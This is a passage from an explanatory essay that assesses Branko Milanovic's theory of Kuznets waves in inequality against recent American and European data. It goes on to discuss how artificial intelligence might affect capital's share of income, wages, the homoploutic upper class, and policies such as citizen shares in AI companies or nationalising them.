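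His other predictions are easier to test. He wrote in 2016 that the American trends would be "very hard to overturn during the next generation", so a large and lasting fall in US inequality before about 2040 would count against this prediction. He did not expect every rich country to follow the same path, and Shaviro inferred from this in his Jotwell review that the United States may become more and more of an exception.

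Milanovic also expects the second peak to be lower than the first, because pensions, unemployment benefits and public health care now hold inequality down. By his own figures, the American Gini for market income had almost reached the level of the first American peak by 2010, so his prediction depends on taxes and transfers continuing to reduce inequality. If a government dismantled them, inequality could rise above the first peak even without any change in technology.

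If inequality does fall, researchers can check whether the five forces caused it, for example by measuring whether technology profits shrank first or whether Asian wages had caught up. But Milanovic lists so many benign and malign forces that almost any fall would match at least one of them. Finding that several of the forces had strengthened while inequality kept rising would be much more informative.

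### The record since the book

American inequality briefly seemed to be turning after the pandemic. Employers struggled to find workers, and wages at the bottom rose faster than wages at the top. In 2023 the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that this had reversed about a quarter of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. They attributed it partly to stronger competition among employers, as young workers without degrees left bad jobs for better-paid ones. Such competition is not one of Milanovic's five forces, although it resembles the labor shortages that raised wages after plagues.

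Household incomes are less encouraging. The U.S. Census Bureau reported that inequality before taxes fell in 2022 for the first time since 2007. The official Gini fell from 49.4 to 48.8, but mainly because middle and top incomes dropped after inflation. Inequality after taxes rose because pandemic payments and a larger child tax credit expired at about the same time.

The improvement soon stalled. The Gini did not change significantly in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, noted in EPI (2025) that incomes that year grew at the top and not in the middle or at the bottom, "reversing recent trends". Separate government figures show the top tenth taking its largest share of income since 2000, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024 shows the top 10 percent*. The same analysis explains that a strong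 job market was not enough to prevent this because the top tenth own most of the financial assets and private businesses, so their share can grow even while other people's wages are rising. This concentration of ownership is the second part of Milanovic's perfect storm.

Equitable Growth (2026) reported that the incomes of the poorest fifth grew by 1.5 percent after inflation in 2025, compared with 2.1 percent overall. Contreras (2026) likewise found that median household income reached a record but lower earners lost ground. These figures cover household income, not hourly wages, so they don't prove that the wage gains at the bottom have disappeared. They do show that those gains didn't start a general fall in inequality.

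Single years are noisy, so a longer period is more informative. Between 2009 and 2024 the ratio of top to bottom incomes after taxes rose from 8.6 to 9.9, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025). The starting year fell during a deep recession, which may exaggerate the trend. Still, nothing in the American record so far contradicts Milanovic's pessimism.

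Inequality has moved differently in other countries the book covers. Britain's official Gini for disposable income has stayed in the mid-thirties since about 1990, so most of the British rise happened in a single decade. On Eurostat's measure, Spain's Gini fell from about 35 in 2015 to about 31 in 2024, while Germany's stayed near 30 and Italy's near 32. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, which count income before taxes, or with the book's, which divide household income differently, so the direction of change is more reliable than the level. Spain's fall may only reflect its recovery from mass unemployment after 2008, which makes it weak evidence that a wave has turned.

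De Zwart had already read the European figures more hopefully than Milanovic. De Zwart argues that several European governments kept inequality in disposable incomes roughly level for decades, without a war, while market forces pushed it upward. If so, these countries never had much of a second wave. This reading fits the prediction that the United States would become an exception, but it fits poorly with a theory in which the same technology and trade drive inequality up everywhere.

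The labor share has fallen, as Milanovic feared. The economist Brent Neiman, in a *New York Times* article quoted in Leiter Reports' *The declining “labor share” of income*, puts the American share at about 53 percent in 2026, the lowest on record and down from about 65 percent after the Second World War. It has fallen quickly in the past few years. Neiman thinks new technology is probably the main cause and that the growing market power of large companies is less important. Milanovic had already built this trend into his 2016 forecast, relying on earlier work by Neiman and Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that labor shares fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest.

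Openness has changed more than he expected. In the book he dismissed a return to local economies as impossible. *The Great Global Transformation*, which his research center, the Stone Center, lists as published in Britain in 2025, describes governments that are retreating from free trade while keeping market-friendly policies at home, a combination he calls national market liberalism. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that governments cut taxes on the rich because globalization forced them to. If that were the whole reason, a retreat from globalization should make redistribution easier. Low taxes on the rich may last partly because capital can still cross borders when goods face tariffs, and partly because the rich have the political power to keep them.

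## What does the theory imply about artificial intelligence?

In *Global Inequality*, Milanovic mentions robots only as one reason to expect a high capital share. He went slightly further in his interview with Gawker about the book, saying that if another technological revolution came "in, say, 50 years, the same type of mechanism could hold".

In 2016, Milanovic was not worried about robots. In *Fascination with anthropomorphism* (2016), a post on his blog, he wrote that they are no different from any other machine, and that people are preoccupied with them because they resemble humans. He also called it a fallacy to think that the economy has a fixed amount of work. *Branko's Lumps* (2016), a reply on the blog EconoSpeak, objected that economists keep attributing this belief to people without evidence that anyone holds it. The objection is fair, since new technology can hurt workers even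 if the amount of work is not fixed. The new jobs may pay less, or machines may do them too.

The theory of Kuznets waves leaves open whether AI would prolong the second wave or start a third. Milanovic does not appear to have called AI a new Kuznets wave, but others have connected AI with Kuznets. For example, a researcher who studied two thousand years of wage inequality in imperial China asked in Asia Times whether Kuznets or Piketty is the better guide to an AI-driven industrial revolution.

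### A longer second wave, or a third

AI could be a late stage of the information technology revolution. It runs on computer chips and networks, and some of the same companies sell it. If so, the second upswing in inequality would last longer, and highly skilled workers and the owners of technology companies would keep pulling ahead.

Alternatively, AI could be a separate revolution with different losers. Computers replaced routine work and made educated workers more valuable, whereas AI can do much of the work that people went to university to learn. The extra pay for education could then shrink while the share of income going to owners of capital rises. Both readings predict rising inequality overall, so the most useful way to tell them apart is the pay gap between graduates and others. A widening gap would suggest that AI is continuing the second wave, while a narrowing gap combined with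 a rising capital share would suggest a third.

If a third upswing began in the 2020s and lasted as long as the first, inequality would rise until about 2100 instead of the 2050s. But Milanovic's theory has no rule for deciding where one technological revolution stops and another starts.

A third wave would also begin with American inequality already high, whereas the second began when inequality in rich countries was near its lowest point on record. The economist Paul Krugman makes a related point, without mentioning waves, in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026). He contrasts the present with the 1950s and 1960s, and argues that extreme inequality will magnify the harm AI does.

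Milanovic has raised the possibility that technological shocks could arrive faster than economies adjust. The result might be a state of permanent transition, according to the summary of the Society of Professional Economists' podcast *Interview with Branko Milanovic*. Inequality might then never have time to fall between revolutions, and it would no longer move in waves.

### From machines to inequality

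Milanovic's recent essays are mostly about capital. In *How to prevent an increase in income inequality due to new technologies*, he compares AI with the self-acting mule, a machine that cotton mills introduced in the 1820s. Machines first replaced unskilled labor and then increasingly skilled labor, and he regards AI as the next step. Income that used to go to workers goes instead to the people who invent, own and invest in the machines.

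AI investment raises capital's share of national income only if the rate of profit does not fall too far. That share equals the ratio of capital to national income multiplied by the rate of profit. If capital is worth three years of national income and earns 10 percent a year, its share is 30 percent. If AI investment raises capital to five years of income, the share rises to 50 percent at the same rate of profit, but only to 35 percent if the rate falls to 7 percent. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, expects the rate to stay the same or rise, or at least not to fall enough to cancel the growth in capital.

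He examines this assumption in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. Companies could invest so much in AI that capital grows faster than profits, lowering the average rate of profit. But AI would also make some older capital worthless, which would push the rate back up by reducing total capital. The owners of the obsolete businesses would be among the losers.

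A higher capital share raises inequality because most people own so little capital. Milanović calculates that 77 percent of households in advanced and middle-income countries receive at most $100 per person a year in cash income from capital. The figure is almost 60 percent in the United States and about half in Norway, South Korea and China. The calculation leaves out the benefit of living in a home one owns, so some of these households may still have wealth.

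A simple formula shows how much the capital share could matter:

Overall Gini = labor share × labor concentration + capital share × capital concentration

The concentration of each kind of income is calculated like a Gini, except that people are ranked by their total income. In an invented example where the concentration is 40 for labor income and 85 for capital income, a capital share of 30 percent gives a Gini of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 85 = 53.5, and a capital share of 50 percent gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 85 = 62.5. If capital income also had a concentration of 40, the Gini would be 40 in both cases.

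Much more equal pay could offset the higher capital share. To keep the Gini at 53.5 with a capital share of 50 percent, the concentration of labor income would have to fall from 40 to 22. The example ignores taxes and benefits, and it assumes that capital stays as concentrated as before. Milanovic doubts that last assumption in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world*, where he calls the rise in inequality from a higher capital share "likely but not certain", because people in the middle of the wealth distribution might also gain capital income.

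### Who would buy the output?

If machines did all the work, capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. Milanovic's *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* argues from both Marxist and neoclassical economics that such an economy could not remain capitalist.

In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, which is the value workers produce beyond their wages. Suppose surplus value always equals wages. A company that spends 100 on machines and materials and 100 on wages gets a surplus of 100, a return of 50 percent. If it spends 190 on machines and materials and only 10 on wages, the surplus is 10 and the return is 5 percent. With no workers there is no surplus, so capitalists have no reason to invest.

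Milanovic thinks a second, labor-intensive sector could restore profits. It would sell services that people want other people to provide, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking and very good teaching. Suppose this sector spends 50 on machines and materials and 150 on wages, and produces a surplus of 150. Adding the automated company's surplus of 10 gives a total of 160 on combined spending of 400. In Marx's theory, competition equalizes returns across sectors, so both would earn 40 percent, and the automated company would make 80 instead of 10.

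In the simpler, neoclassical version of the argument, it is unclear who could buy the output if nobody earns wages. Only growth in labor-intensive work, or massive redistribution to people without jobs, would keep up demand.

One reader objected, in a comment under the essay, that the economist Michał Kalecki had shown profits to equal investment plus what capitalists consume, so owners could sell to one another and still make profits in an economy without wages. This is a serious objection to the claim about demand, and it makes the outlook for everyone else worse, because the owners would not need them as customers. Another reader doubted that people who grow up with AI-made music and writing will keep paying extra for human work.

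### The end of the working rich?

In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world*, Milanovic imagines a rich country with four classes. The lowest is a "surplus population" that has no work, lives on benefits and watches cheap streamed entertainment. The second is made up of service workers who earn low or moderate wages and could lose their jobs to AI at any time. People in the third have both high salaries and high capital incomes, and the top class consists of perhaps thousands of extremely rich owners. He compares this to pre-industrial societies, which also lacked a large middle class.

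Inequality would then rise even if capital's share of income did not, because the benefits paid to the surplus population would be much lower than their former wages. Milanovic expects serious political trouble if the surplus population reaches 15 or 20 percent of the labor force, and thinks some of the new rich might lead them against their rivals.

He calls the third class homoploutic. In the essay he suggests that it might grow, because its members can use their high incomes to buy shares in successful companies. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), his later *Noema* article with Nils Gilman, is gloomier about this class. It counts as homoploutic anyone who is in the top tenth by labor income, by capital income and by total income. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans. Milanović and Gilman write that AI is about to test this class. The summary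 of the Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the forty-year arrangement in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income is ending.

Homoploutic families have been secure because a salary protects them when the stock market falls, and investments protect them when they lose a job. According to Milanovic and Gilman's figures, people in the top tenth by both labor and capital income receive about $20,500 each from capital, or more than $80,000 for a household of four. In 2022 the top 1 percent of American capital owners received almost $100,000 each. If AI took away their salaries, homoploutic families would still be comfortable, but they would fall far behind people who live mainly from capital. The top of society would look more like it did in the nineteenth century. That would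 fit a third wave better than a longer second one, although this is an inference, and Milanovic and Gilman are not known to have argued it.

### What Milanovic would do about it

Milanovic has favored wider ownership of capital since before the current AI boom. In *Understanding Global Inequality*, Milanovic (2016) said that redistribution through taxes and transfers had reached its limits, at least for taxes on the middle class, and that governments should make pre-tax incomes more equal. In *How to prevent an increase in income inequality*, he admits that earlier attempts to spread ownership achieved little. Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" mostly meant selling public housing, and American plans that give workers shares never had strong enough tax incentives. He sees no obvious reason why companies should pay chief executives in shares but not other workers.

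He now also sees plenty of room to raise taxes on capital. By his figures, an American pays a marginal rate of 35 percent on labor income above $400,000 but 15 percent on capital income. In *New capitalism III*, Milanovic (2025) argues that the tax system should if anything favor wages, because work takes effort and earning capital income does not. He would also have governments claim a share of the profits from technologies they helped to fund and, in extreme cases, ban some purely speculative financial activities.

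Milanovic's proposals in *Three types of literature* (September 2026) are more radical. One is a guaranteed minimum income for people who lose their jobs to AI, though he worries about the psychological and social effects of life without work. Another is to give every citizen shares in the top AI companies, with no right to resell them. The last is to nationalize those companies and pay out the profits through a public fund. Shares and nationalization would have similar effects on inequality, but only nationalization would give the state control of the companies. He supports it mainly on safety grounds, because AI researchers themselves say that competition leaves companies no time to consider catastrophic risks.

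The invented example suggests how large citizen shares would need to be. To keep the Gini at 53.5 when the capital share reaches 50 percent, capital concentration would have to fall from 85 to 67. The government could achieve this by dividing about a fifth of all capital income, or roughly a tenth of national income, equally among everyone. Shares in a few AI companies would be enough only if those companies became a very large part of the economy.

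### The five peaceful forces and AI

Milanovic hoped, though doubtfully, that technology would start to favor low-skilled workers, and this hope now has some experimental support. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by about 30 percent among the less skilled and experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. In a randomized experiment, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem. People with more education did better, but access to AI removed about three-quarters of the gap.

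These results measure productivity rather than pay, and they cannot show whether companies will keep hiring novices. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Fortune (2026) reported research from IESE Business School, based on 138 million workers. It found that starting pay at exposed companies fell most for junior roles and stayed flat or rose for senior ones, the opposite of what the experiments gave reason to hope.

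But AI may not be the main cause of weaker hiring of young workers. Leigh cites research suggesting that working from home explains much of the slowdown in American youth hiring, because new employees are harder to train remotely. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that the companies adopting chatbots were not driving the fall in early-career jobs. Entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up.

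AI could also reduce the extra pay for education, as Milanovic hoped more schooling would, if it let less educated people do the work of graduates. This could happen even if average schooling stayed the same.

The evidence on rents is mixed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year, as one would expect if competitors were catching up quickly. Yet the Associated Press reported that the AI company Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, so investors evidently expect large profits to last. Both can be true if the profit on each model disappears quickly but the leading companies keep releasing better models. In that case, rents as a whole would not fade as Milanovic hoped.

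Leigh also worries about concentration. Factories used to buy their own machines and offices their own computers, but many businesses now rent AI from a few suppliers, which could charge the rest of the economy like the owners of toll roads. He adds that AI threatens service exports from India and the Philippines. A decline in these exports would weaken another of the five forces, because wages there would catch up with those in rich countries more slowly.

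Milanovic is no more hopeful about progressive politics than he was in 2016. In Pinedo Texidor's interview *Branko Milanovic* (2025), he warned that "political power tends to move toward those who have money". He has since written that Silicon Valley's leaders want to remove many decisions from popular control.

### Can wages rise as labor's share falls?

The average wage can rise even if workers receive a smaller share of income, because the average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. If the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent, the average wage still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than about 11 percent.

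Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation in the United States has lowered the labor share but raised wages by making workers more productive. They estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that when the share falls by 1 percent of its level, the average wage rises by 2.4 percent. They conclude that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

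The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is doubtful. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes if one counts capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. They also assume a competitive economy. If companies increase their share of income through market power, they expect wages to fall. So whether AI profits are rents matters for the level of pay as well as for inequality.

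Their result is compatible with Milanovic's account of inequality. They say that a falling labor share makes incomes and wealth more unequal because so few people own much capital. But the result counts against the assumption that ordinary workers must become poorer as this happens.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, is less optimistic about wages. He argues that AI investment is crowding out housing and manufacturing. Data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so the shift reduces overall demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

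### Would inequality still come down?

Inequality fell in the first Kuznets wave partly because unions and socialist parties were strong. Workers could stop production by striking, and governments needed millions of soldiers. AI could weaken both sources of bargaining power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as AI becomes a general substitute for labor, there is less need to pay people. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a future in which human expertise loses its economic value, and ask how democracy could remain stable without a labor market that spreads income widely. Turchin's *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* argues that social power determines who gains and who loses from a new technology.

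For Kuznets waves, this suggests that an AI upswing in inequality might have no downswing. None of these works is about Kuznets waves, so this is an inference from Milanovic's history of the first one. His own essays suggest that people without work would still have some power, because a large, angry surplus population could destabilize the state. That might force the rich to share, but it could also lead to the kind of violence he counts among the malign forces.

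People who cannot strike can also win redistribution. Pensioners do not work, but Milanovic argues that their demands helped reduce inequality during the first Kuznets wave. However, most pensioners had earned their claims over a working life, so people who had never had a job would have to rely on votes alone to win theirs.
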